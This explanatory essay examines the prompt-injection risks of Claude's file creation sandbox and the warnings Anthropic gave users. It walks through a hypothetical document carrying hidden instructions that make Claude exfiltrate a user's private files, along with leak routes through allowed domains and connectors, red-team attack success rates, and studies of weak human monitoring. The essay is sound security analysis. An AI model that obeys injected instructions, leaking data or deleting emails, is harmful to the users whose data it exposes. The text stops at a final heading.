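# Anthropic's Security Warnings for Claude's File Creation Feature (September 2025)

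## What Anthropic released, what it warned of and what customers could control

On 9 September 2025 Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops large language models, released a file creation feature that lets Claude, its AI assistant, make and edit Excel spreadsheets, Word documents, PowerPoint slides and PDFs. Before that, Claude had answered with text or with items that stayed inside the app. If someone asks for a monthly budget, Claude writes and runs a program that builds the spreadsheet, then returns the finished file. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment on Anthropic's servers.

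Programs like this often need packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers publish on the internet, so Anthropic gave the sandbox limited internet access. Anthropic warned users at release that this access "may put your data at risk".

### How a document can leak data

Suppose a purchasing manager who has linked Claude to the company's Google Drive uploads a supplier's price proposal and asks for a one-page summary. Someone has added a paragraph to the proposal, in white type on a white page, telling Claude to find the manager's notes on competing bids, copy them into a file, and send the file to a certain web address. Claude reads this paragraph, which the manager never sees, along with the rest of the proposal.

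This is prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI model into serving them by putting instructions into content it will read. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) explains that the attack works because a language model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The model receives the user's request and the supplier's text as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Models do not respond identically every time, so the hidden paragraph may fail in one conversation and succeed in another.

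If the notes reach the supplier, that is data exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. Willison argues that this is easy when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. In the manager's conversation, the Drive folder holds the private data, the proposal is the untrusted content, and the sandbox's internet connection provides the link to the outside. Without that connection, Claude may still obey the hidden paragraph, but the sandbox cannot deliver the notes.

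Anthropic restricted the sandbox's internet connection with an allowlist, a list of the domains that the sandbox may contact. This stops an attacker from receiving stolen data unless they can collect it at a listed domain.

### The release of 9 September 2025

The feature began as a preview for individual subscribers on the Max plan and organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans. Users had to turn it on under "Experimental" in their settings, where it was called "Upgraded file creation and analysis", according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025). Anthropic's *Release notes* record that the feature reached Pro, the cheaper individual plan, on 29 September, and the phone apps for all paid plans on the same day.

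Claude could already run some code. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced an analysis tool, which *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* described as a way for Claude to write and run JavaScript. That code ran in the user's own browser. The new feature gave Claude a computer environment on Anthropic's servers, with a command line, two programming languages and the ability to install more software. Developers could already get something similar through Anthropic's programming interface, but Willison (2025), in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, noted that ordinary Claude users had never been able to run arbitrary code in a container (a common way of building a sandbox) on Anthropic's servers. Turning on the new feature turned off the analysis tool, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced that code execution was replacing that tool.

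Willison spent launch day investigating the container, mostly by asking Claude to run commands and checking their output. It ran Ubuntu Linux with Python 3.12 and Node.js 18, and had 9 gigabytes of memory and about 5 gigabytes of disk. When he tested the network, Claude got "forbidden" errors from a website where it tried to fetch a data file and from a public test site, and it could not load Google. But when Willison asked for a Python package by name, the installation worked. The container's settings indicated that its traffic went through a proxy, an intermediary server, which apparently let through only requests to an approved list of domains.

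Willison then found the list in Anthropic's help article. It had eleven domains:

- two of Anthropic's own, api.anthropic.com and statsig.anthropic.com
- the code-hosting site github.com
- five domains of npm and Yarn, which distribute JavaScript packages
- three domains that distribute Python packages

Anthropic later added to the list two Ubuntu domains, by early October 2025, and three domains for the programming language Rust, by November 2026, bringing the total to sixteen.

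The list is short, but some of the sites on it can receive data as well as supply it. Willison guessed that Anthropic kept warning about leaks, despite locking down so much of the network, because it knew how many ways data could leak through github.com alone. He also pointed out that the comparable feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT had no internet access. This meant that it could not install extra packages, but also that an injected instruction could do less damage.

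### The warning and the two threats

Anthropic put its warning in three places, with very different amounts of detail. It ended the announcement, after the instructions for getting started, with two sentences warning that internet access might put data at risk and telling users to monitor chats closely. On the settings page, Willison recorded, Anthropic wrote in the description of the feature's switch that it gave Claude network access, "which has security risks", and repeated the advice about monitoring. Neither notice mentioned that a document could be the source of the danger, so our purchasing manager could have read both and still seen no reason to worry about a supplier's PDF.

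In the help article linked from the announcement, Anthropic explained that a bad actor could trick Claude by inconspicuously adding instructions to external files or websites. Those instructions could lead Claude to download untrusted code and run it in the sandbox, or to read sensitive data from a connected source and use the sandbox to send it out over the network.

The second threat, the one in the manager's case, depends on what the user has connected. Claude can draw on projects, which are collections of files and instructions kept in Claude, and on connectors, which link Claude to other services such as Google Drive. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic named prompts, projects, MCP data and Google integrations as information that Claude could be tricked into sending to malicious third parties.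 By early October 2025, the help article included a note that an attacker can extract only what Claude can reach in that conversation through the user's prompt, a project or an active connection, so a chat with no connectors or project files exposes much less.

Anthropic advised users to monitor Claude while using the feature and to stop it if it used or accessed data unexpectedly. Willison objected on launch day that this left users to deal with the problem. The preview has since ended, but the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* still describes the threats and gives the advice almost word for word as he quoted them that day.

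### Safeguards and switches before 21 October 2025

Anthropic did not rely on monitoring alone. Underhill (2025), in *New Claude Feature Turns Into a Hacker’s Playground*, and Constantinescu (2025), in *Anthropic Claude’s New File Feature Raises Security Red Flags*, described most of its safeguards within two days of the launch. PPC Land's *Claude launches file creation for professional documents* gives a fuller account of the help article as it stood in early October, although it mistakes that month for the launch date. Together they show these measures in place during the preview:

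- Users could turn the feature on or off at any time, follow summaries of what Claude was doing, and review its actions in the sandbox.
- A classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, stopped execution when it detected an attempt.
- No two users shared a sandbox.
- Anthropic limited how long a task and a sandbox could run, and capped their network, computing and storage resources.
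- Individual subscribers could not publicly share conversations that contained created files.

Anthropic said these measures applied its framework for safe and trustworthy agents, published in August 2025. It also reported red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. It urged organisations to judge the protections against their own security requirements before enabling the feature.

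Several of the measures do little to protect the purchasing manager. Separate sandboxes protect one customer from another, but the hidden paragraph works inside the manager's own session. A time limit interrupts a long malicious process, but uploading a page of notes takes seconds. The classifier and the allowlist are the remaining automatic barriers, and the manager has to notice anything they miss. Anthropic gives no detection rate for the classifier in the help article. Three months before the launch, Willison had argued that even a filter catching 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security.

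Organisations could also switch the feature on or off for the whole company. On the Enterprise plan it was off by default, and an owner (an administrator of the organisation's account) had to enable it before each employee could opt in. On the Team plan it was on by default for the organisation, but each employee still had to opt in. The PPC Land account mentions no separate switch for the network. Customers could use file creation with Anthropic's allowlist or not use the feature at all. On 10 September, Underhill sensibly advised security teams to enforce allowlists for outgoing requests, but the sandbox ran on Anthropic's servers and Anthropic set the list.

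### Network controls from 21 October 2025

On 21 October 2025 Anthropic ended the preview and made the feature generally available on paid plans "with network and egress controls". Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts could now decide how much network egress (traffic that leaves the sandbox for the internet) to allow, which they could not do during the preview. The date comes from an update line at the top of the announcement; the release notes have no entry for that day.

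The help article describes four settings. By late October 2025 it listed "package managers only" as the default, and users could also add specific domains. The setting that opens all domains was in the article by May 2026 at the latest. The table follows the article's November 2026 wording for what each setting permits, and each row adds to the one above it.

| Egress setting | What Claude can do | Leak paths that remain |
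|---|---|---|
| Off | Run code with the packages already installed | Connectors; web search and web fetch |
| Package managers only | Install packages from the approved domains | Approved domains where an attacker can receive data |
| Package managers and specific domains | Contact domains that the owner has added | The added domains |
| All domains | Contact any site not on Anthropic's legal blocklist | Almost any server, including the attacker's own |

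The "package managers only" setting can still expose a user's data. The approved domains include Anthropic's own API, and in late October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that an attacker could use it to take a user's data while this default was in force. The safety of the next setting in the table depends on which domains an owner adds. The cloud storage company Box tells Claude customers in *Upload and download PDFs, PowerPoint, Word and Excel files* to add "*.box.com" and two other patterns so that Claude can transfer files. The asterisk allows every address under box.com, and those addresses are meant to receive and store files.

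Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with network access off, then allow package managers, then add particular domains as the business needs them. This advice was in the help article by May 2026, but it cannot date from the launch, when the network setting did not exist. Anthropic reasons that disabling the network is a last barrier that stops data from leaving even if an injection succeeds or the sandbox has a flaw.

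Anthropic overstates the protection when it writes that disabling network access "eliminates this risk entirely". A few paragraphs later it notes that communication through MCP integrations remains possible whatever the egress setting. The note is the one administrators should rely on, because a connector does not use the sandbox's network connection and still works when that connection is closed. If the purchasing manager's Claude can send email or write to a shared folder through a connector, a hidden instruction could be written to use that route instead. Anthropic tells organisations to evaluate their MCP configurations separately. Since 28 May 2026, administrators on Enterprise plans have been able to choose which connectors, and which individual functions of a connector, each group of employees may use.

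Claude's web tools are another exception. Willison had noticed on launch day that web search and web fetch, which retrieves a page for Claude to read, operated outside the container. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, a guide to its mode for longer tasks, confirms that egress settings apply to neither. Fetching a page can leak data because the address can carry information to whoever runs the site. Anthropic therefore limits web fetch to addresses that the user has supplied or that a search has returned, but Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher had found a flaw in this restriction. Team and Enterprise owners can turn web search off. According to the same guide, a change to the network setting does not affect a Cowork session already under way, so an owner who discovers a leak cannot close that session's connection by changing the setting.

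### The defaults in November 2026

As owners gained these controls, Anthropic also stopped requiring users to opt in. As of November 2026, the help article lists the feature as on by default for everyone on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, for Team organisations and for new Enterprise organisations. TechRadar's *Claude just made its most powerful tools free* reported that Anthropic had extended the feature to free accounts and given them connectors at the same time.

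Network access is also on by default for individuals, limited to approved sources. A person with a free account can therefore link a private data source, upload a stranger's document and have all three parts of the lethal trifecta in one conversation, without opening the settings page where Anthropic had put its warning in September 2025. New Enterprise organisations, the customers most likely to employ a security team, start with network access off.

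Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* gives two different defaults for network access in new Team organisations. It states under "Availability" that access is off until an owner enables it, but under "How to get started" that egress is on, with access to package managers only. The May 2026 version contained this contradiction, and it was still there six months later. The list of settings does not resolve it. Anthropic labels "package managers only" the default for both Team and Enterprise, yet new Enterprise organisations start with egress off, so the label may only mean the option that applies once an owner turns egress on. A Team owner can find out only by checking "Capabilities" in the organisation's settings.

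## Anthropic's case for releasing the feature with a warning

Anthropic released file creation knowing that a hidden instruction could get past its defences. It explains why in documents about AI agents in general. Anthropic uses "agent" to mean a model that decides for itself which steps to take and which tools to use. Claude acts as an agent when it writes a program to build a spreadsheet, runs it, reads the error message and tries again.

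Two of these documents came out in August 2025, shortly before the launch. The most detailed ones date from March to May 2026. They show how Anthropic defends this way of releasing products, but they are weaker evidence of what it thought in September 2025.

### The argument against waiting

In a March 2026 submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) argued that if a person had to approve every action an agent took, much of the benefit would disappear and the person might as well do the task themselves. For example, someone who had to approve each command while Claude built a budget would be better off making it themselves in Excel.

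Anthropic also holds that nobody can make such an agent completely safe. "No model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs," it told NIST. A company that waited for a complete defence would therefore never release its agents. Delay also means that customers lose the extra productivity, developers who care less about security gain ground, and the company learns less. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, its August 2025 announcement of an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser, Anthropic wrote that internal testing cannot reproduce the full complexity of how people browse.

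Anthropic also thought the timing favoured early release. It told NIST that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking AI agents, and that developers should use this time to strengthen their products.

On this view, a developer should use several imperfect defences against attackers, tell customers what risk remains, and let them decide how much data and access to give the agent. Anthropic calls this "careful iteration" and contrasts it with waiting for perfection and with accepting unmanaged risk. Its example is the Chrome extension, which it first released to about a thousand subscribers.

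Anthropic does not treat a warning as enough for every release. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 article by its engineers, says the company did not ship Claude Mythos Preview in April because it judged that the model could do too much damage. By contrast, the article calls the possible damage from code execution in the Claude app "minimal" because the container is temporary and cannot reach the files on the user's computer.

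That overstates the protection for the purchasing manager, whose notes on competing bids are in Google Drive. The container keeps Claude away from the manager's laptop, but the connector gives it access to the notes. The engineers wrote that their work before launch was mostly traditional security, meant to protect Anthropic's own infrastructure and keep customers separate from one another. A supplier's proposal containing malicious instructions could expose the manager's notes without threatening either.

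Anthropic made most of this argument explicitly in its documents: the need for autonomy, the impossibility of a perfect defence, the use of layered safeguards, and the customer's choice of tools and data. Applying the argument to file creation is partly an inference. Anthropic said that the feature's safeguards applied its framework for agents, but it did not argue in its general documents that this feature was ready for release with a warning. It is also an inference that Anthropic thought the warning gave users enough information to choose well, drawn from the fact that it released the feature with so little else to guide them.

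### How the safeguards match the August 2025 framework

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* has five principles, and the file creation safeguards fit some of them much better than others.

The first is human control. Anthropic wrote that people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. For example, if an agent finds that a company is overspending on software, someone should approve before it cancels any subscriptions. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, must ask before it changes anything. File creation offered coarser control. Users could turn the feature off or stop a task in progress, but the safeguards Anthropic listed for the preview did not include Claude asking before it sent data out of the sandbox.

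The summaries of Claude's work and the option to review its actions serve the principle of transparency. Anthropic conceded in the framework that the right level of detail is hard to find, because too little leaves people unable to judge the agent's progress and too much overwhelms them. A summary would protect the purchasing manager only if it showed that Claude had opened the folder of competing bids and the manager read it before the upload finished.

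The principle of alignment with human values concerns agents that misread what people want. Anthropic's example is an agent that is asked to organise files and deletes those it thinks are duplicates. Anthropic had no reliable way to measure this kind of failure, and wrote that control and transparency would be particularly important until it did. None of the file creation safeguards addresses the problem directly, though the advice to stop Claude if it uses data unexpectedly covers mistakes as well as attacks.

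Anthropic cited its controls over connectors as a privacy protection. Users can grant access once or permanently, and administrators on Enterprise plans can decide which connectors employees may link. For file creation, Anthropic added separate sandboxes and a ban on publicly sharing conversations that contained files.

The classifier comes directly from the framework's fifth principle, security, under which Anthropic said that Claude already used classifiers to detect prompt injection. But the framework does not mention sandboxes or limits on internet access, although the allowlist was the only barrier against leaks that did not depend on anyone recognising the attack. Anthropic was giving this barrier more weight by March 2026, when it told NIST that network egress deserved particular attention as "the choke point for data leaving the system".

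### Who is responsible for which layer

In the NIST submission, Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness and the environment. The harness is the software that runs the model step by step, passes it the results of its actions and keeps a record of them. The environment includes the sandbox and its network rules.

Anthropic expects developers to make their models resist attack, and deployers, the organisations that use agents, to follow established security practices: sandboxes, the narrowest access that will do the job, monitoring and audit logs. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), its April follow-up to the framework, Anthropic wrote that its own safeguards "are not a guarantee", so it asked customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. It is blunter with users of the browser extension,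 telling them in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including the messages it sends and the purchases it makes.

This division suits file creation less well than it suits a bank that builds its own agent on Anthropic's models, because Anthropic trained the model, wrote the harness and ran the sandbox for file creation. Customers chose only whether to use the feature, which documents to upload and which connectors to link.

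Anthropic told NIST that the harness and the environment determine how much harm a failure causes. A model that obeys an injected instruction can do more damage in a sandbox with broad access than in a tightly restricted one. Anthropic's claim that customers choose their own exposure was therefore weak during the preview, and became stronger once owners could turn off network access and still use the feature.

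Customers also need to understand the risk they are accepting. In the submission, Anthropic said that organisations in regulated sectors cannot make informed decisions about risk without standard ways to test their own use of agents against threats such as prompt injection. A month later it wrote that no rigorous standard existed for comparing how well agents resist such threats, and that each company used its own tests, which nobody independently verified. It wants NIST and industry groups to maintain shared benchmarks. But in September 2025 it had urged organisations to judge file creation against their own security requirements, and by its later account they had no standard way to do so.

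### Disclosures with and without figures

Anthropic could have published its own test results for the feature, as it had just done for the Chrome extension. For that pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that made Claude do what the attacker wanted, was 23.6% without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, Claude followed instructions in an email posing as a message from the user's employer and deleted the user's emails without asking. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in invisible form fields or in a tab's title, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

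All of these tests used an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for confirmation less often. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic did not recommend this mode, but he still called the 11.2% figure Anthropic had published "a catastrophic failure rate".

About two weeks later, Anthropic released file creation. It said it had red-teamed this feature too, but the two-sentence warning in its announcement included no results. The later publications most likely to include them don't either. *How we contain Claude across products* describes the container behind the feature but reports no attack success rate for it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report Anthropic published with the model, divides prompt injection tests into tool use, coding, computer use and browser use, with no separate test of file creation.

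Anthropic's warning for file creation described the damage a failure could do but did not estimate how likely one was. This omission is partly defensible, because Anthropic argues that customers should ask how much damage a compromised agent could do, and its help article named the kinds of data that Claude could be tricked into sending. But its engineers also wrote that risk has two components, the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do.

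Anthropic published more figures over time for other products. In November 2025 it retested the Chrome extension with an automated, adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, allowing 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

Many of the later figures come from system cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the results for coding attacks on Opus 4.8. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Browser Agent Faces 31.5% Hijack Rate Pre-Safeguards*, OpenAI and Google provided less comprehensive data. Anthropic has kept up the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing its newest system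 card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section on prompt injection in agents.

In summer 2026, Anthropic moved the Chrome extension from preview to general availability and published results from a harder test, shown in the last two rows of the table.

| Model | Surface | Attacker and attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Browser | 123 test cases | 23.6%; 11.2% with safeguards | Anthropic |
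| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%; 1.4% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 and 100 attempts | About 0.1% and 5–6% | Anthropic |
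| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Internal test combining known techniques | Under 0.08% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5, retested in 2026 | Browser | Attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6%; 16.7% with 2025 safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Attacks from professional red-teamers | 3.8%; 0% with 2026 safeguards | Anthropic |

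### Why the rates do not form one trend line

The rows of the table measure different things, so the drop from 23.6% to zero does not show that Anthropic has nearly solved the problem.

How well a model resists attacks depends heavily on the surface, meaning the kind of task or product in which it meets them. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. File creation combines running code with reading strangers' documents and private files from connectors, so a purchasing manager can learn little about its safety from a good score in coding.

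The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attack on Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, at 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The single-attempt rate is a closer guide to the risk from a supplier who sends one doctored proposal to one company, but a criminal who sends the same document to a thousand companies could expect about one success even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance.

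The measured failure rate also depends on the attacker's skill. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic explains that it retired its old test because no attack in it still succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. On the harder test that replaced it, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the 1.4% that Anthropic had published that month. The rate was higher because the attacks had improved. Results for Opus 4.8 in the browser vary just as widely. Anthropic's help page gives a rate below 0.08%, while ThreatCluster, citing the system card, reports 31.5% before safeguards and about 1% after.

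Anthropic also changed how it ran and scored the tests. For the 2026 results, it used a new grading system that produces fewer false positives, and it let the models reason before acting, which it had not done in November 2025. It counted only attacks that the model encountered, leaving out those that Claude never reached because of the route it took through a task. For the evaluation of Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic also corrected grading problems in Gray Swan's benchmark, according to *Gray Swan*, an online profile of the firm. The fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 5–6% for Opus 4.7 may therefore be partly due to the changes in scoring.

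Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show progress. In the November 2025 test, the older Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of 10.7% with the pilot's safeguards. Replacing it with Opus 4.5 lowered the rate to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards lowered it to 2.0%. Most of that year's gain therefore came from better safeguards, which supports Anthropic's case for layered defences. The models themselves improved later. On the harder browser test, the rate without extra safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

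With the 2026 safeguards added, no attack in the harder test succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rated low-severity. Anthropic still calls prompt injection "a moving target", and its own retired test is good evidence for that.

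## The objection that users were left to manage the risk

Anthropic's case for release relies partly on users to limit what Claude can reach and stop it when it does something unexpected. On launch day, Willison wrote that the advice to monitor Claude looked like "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", but added that he was "not sure what more they can do".

### Willison's assessment and the press reports

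Two early press reports quoted Willison's complaint but left out his doubt. In the Ars Technica article *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks*, Benj Edwards ended the quotation at "users" and added that the advice put the burden of security entirely on the user of a product marketed as hands-off. The next day, Underhill quoted the same words right after accusing the AI industry of a "ship first, secure later" mentality. Both quotations are accurate, but someone who read only these articles would think Willison opposed the release.

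His review was mostly enthusiastic. ChatGPT's equivalent had been the language-model feature he valued most since early 2023, and he expected the ability to install packages to make Claude's version very useful. But he suspected that data could leak through github.com, and decided to be cautious with any data he badly wanted to keep private if there was the slightest chance of malicious instructions reaching Claude. That rule is sensible for someone who can choose what to upload, but the purchasing manager can't easily follow it, because the job involves reading suppliers' documents alongside confidential notes.

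Willison was firmer in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork and told its users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026), he wrote that it was unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". He still credited Anthropic with warning users honestly, because no company can guarantee its filters will stop every future attack. He also admitted that he often ran Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. Two days later he reported that the security firm PromptArmor had found a way to steal files through Cowork.

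In May 2026 Willison called Anthropic's account of its sandboxes a "fantastic overview". He wrote that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

### Three separate claims

People who object to the release may mean that ordinary users cannot monitor Claude, that Anthropic could have done more, or that Anthropic should not have shipped the feature. Each claim needs different evidence. Willison clearly held only the first about this kind of product.

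Willison (2025) had made a similar point about the Chrome extension two weeks before file creation came out, writing that it was unreasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about its security risks. Anthropic's best reply is that it does not ask users to check everything. *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells people not to expect to validate every command, but to look for broader signs of trouble, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned or a task growing beyond what they asked for. The purchasing manager does not need to read Python to find it odd that Claude has opened the folder of competing bids when asked to summarise one proposal. Monitoring is also only one defence, alongside the classifier and the allowlist.

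Willison said he was unsure whether Anthropic could have done more. Underhill came closer to saying it could have, concluding that developers should build security into every layer rather than add it later. At least two further measures were available at launch. OpenAI already ran its equivalent without internet access, and Anthropic's own Chrome extension asked users before high-risk actions such as sharing personal data.

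Anthropic can answer that file creation works better when Claude can install packages, and that it gave organisations a setting to control network access six weeks later. Installing packages is a good reason to offer internet access, but it does not explain why customers had to accept that access to use the feature during the preview. Anthropic could also have published a detailed account of the sandbox at launch, rather than eight months later.

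Willison did not write that Anthropic should have held back the file creation feature. He came close to saying that about the Chrome extension, since he expected the whole idea of a browser agent to be "fatally flawed" and doubted that releasing one could be wise without completely reliable protection. It was reasonable to judge the two products differently, because a browser agent can act on sites where the user is logged in, while the file creation sandbox could contact only eleven domains at launch. Underhill came closest to opposing the release of the file creation feature with his charge about shipping first, but he then advised security teams on how to use it more safely.

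Anthropic's best reply is that a company waiting for a perfect defence would never release an agent. That argument is more persuasive if the safeguards work without the user's help. If they rely on users monitoring Claude, the argument's strength depends largely on whether users can do that.

### Approving actions and watching a chat

Most of Anthropic's published evidence about human oversight comes from Claude Code's permission prompts. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and said that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

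Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax reported on one that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and a classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify letting the classifier take over most approvals.

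Independent work also finds that people click through prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. Even people who read prompts can find them hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In some cases the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows any code in the script to run.

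File creation requires users to watch Claude as it works, whereas a permission prompt stops the agent before it acts and shows the person which action to consider. When Claude builds a spreadsheet or summarises a proposal, it keeps working unless the user steps in. The purchasing manager would have to be looking at the screen, realise that the bids folder had nothing to do with the task, and stop Claude during an upload that takes seconds. Monitoring spares users the repeated questions that wear them down, but it gives them less help when they need it. Poor results with prompts therefore suggest that monitoring would also work poorly, though they do not measure it directly.

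The behaviour of experienced Claude Code users gives Anthropic's advice some support. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic study, they let Claude act without approval more often than beginners do (over 40%, compared with 20%), but they also interrupt it more (about 9%, compared with 5%). Anthropic's engineers think these users have stopped checking each step and instead intervene when Claude goes off track. The engineers warn that this works only for people technical and attentive enough to notice when it does. The figures do not show how many interruptions stopped something harmful.

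Many people will not watch Claude work at all. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company tried an agent that operates a web browser, and eight wanted to leave it running while they did other work. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

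### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly. The researchers compromised an agent and gave 303 people realistic tasks to complete with it. In one task, a CV contained hidden instructions that changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak private information and delete the evidence. Each participant did three of nine tasks, and afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

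Among people who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% sensed that something was wrong and 2.7% correctly described the attack. Among those interrupted by a dialog box at a suspicious output, the figures were 25.0% and 17.2%. The group sizes in the paper are inconsistent, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. Most people missed the attacks under every kind of warning, and technical professionals did slightly worse than other users. Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe.

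The disclaimer result is more relevant to file creation. An interrupting alert works only if software has already found something suspicious, and Anthropic's classifier stops Claude when that happens. If the classifier misses an attack, the purchasing manager has only the general warning.

People do somewhat better when an agent asks them about a specific action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied a case much like the manager's. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to put the raw invoices into the file. The agent then asks for permission to send an innocent-looking report to an approved recipient.

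In the study, 80 volunteers judged requests like this, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they could also see the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions, and 24.2% when the interface also connected those actions and stated their combined effect. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance. Better information clearly helped, but even with the best display, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests when they had nothing else to do.

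None of the participants in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* worked in the software industry, so they were more like typical users of file creation. They supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones, and about a third of them let the agent read private messages that it did not need. Another group wrote rules in advance. They mostly told the agent to ask them each time, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it asked about. No attacker was involved, and some of these actions looked helpful, so the study shows how readily people let an agent go beyond their request, which Anthropic tells users to watch for.

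Research on ordinary mistakes suggests the same. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They easily spotted faulty work when they saw an automatic check fail. A successful data theft gives the user no such signal, because the requested summary can look normal.

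Anthropic offers summaries of Claude's actions to make monitoring easier. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart held only two. The researchers concluded that a log detailed enough to reveal errors overwhelms people, while a short summary can hide the errors. They designed a better display, which helped another 12 people find errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate.

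The best evidence that watching an agent can work comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which 22 people used web pages designed to manipulate them, such as shops that slip extra items into the cart. Each person did half the tasks alone and, for the other half, watched a recording of an agent, which they could pause or skip if they disagreed with what the agent did. With the agent, people avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two. They often did what Anthropic asks of users and stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This helped them avoid manipulation they had not recognised. But they were watching one short task at a time in a supervised session, and the manipulation was on the page in front of them. They also noticed fewer manipulative designs than when they worked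 alone.

None of these studies tested file creation, but together they are good evidence that ordinary users cannot reliably monitor an agent. The advice to monitor the agent is still worth giving, because careful people will sometimes catch an attack, but it is a poor basis for deciding that an employee can safely combine strangers' documents with confidential files.

### Matching isolation to the user

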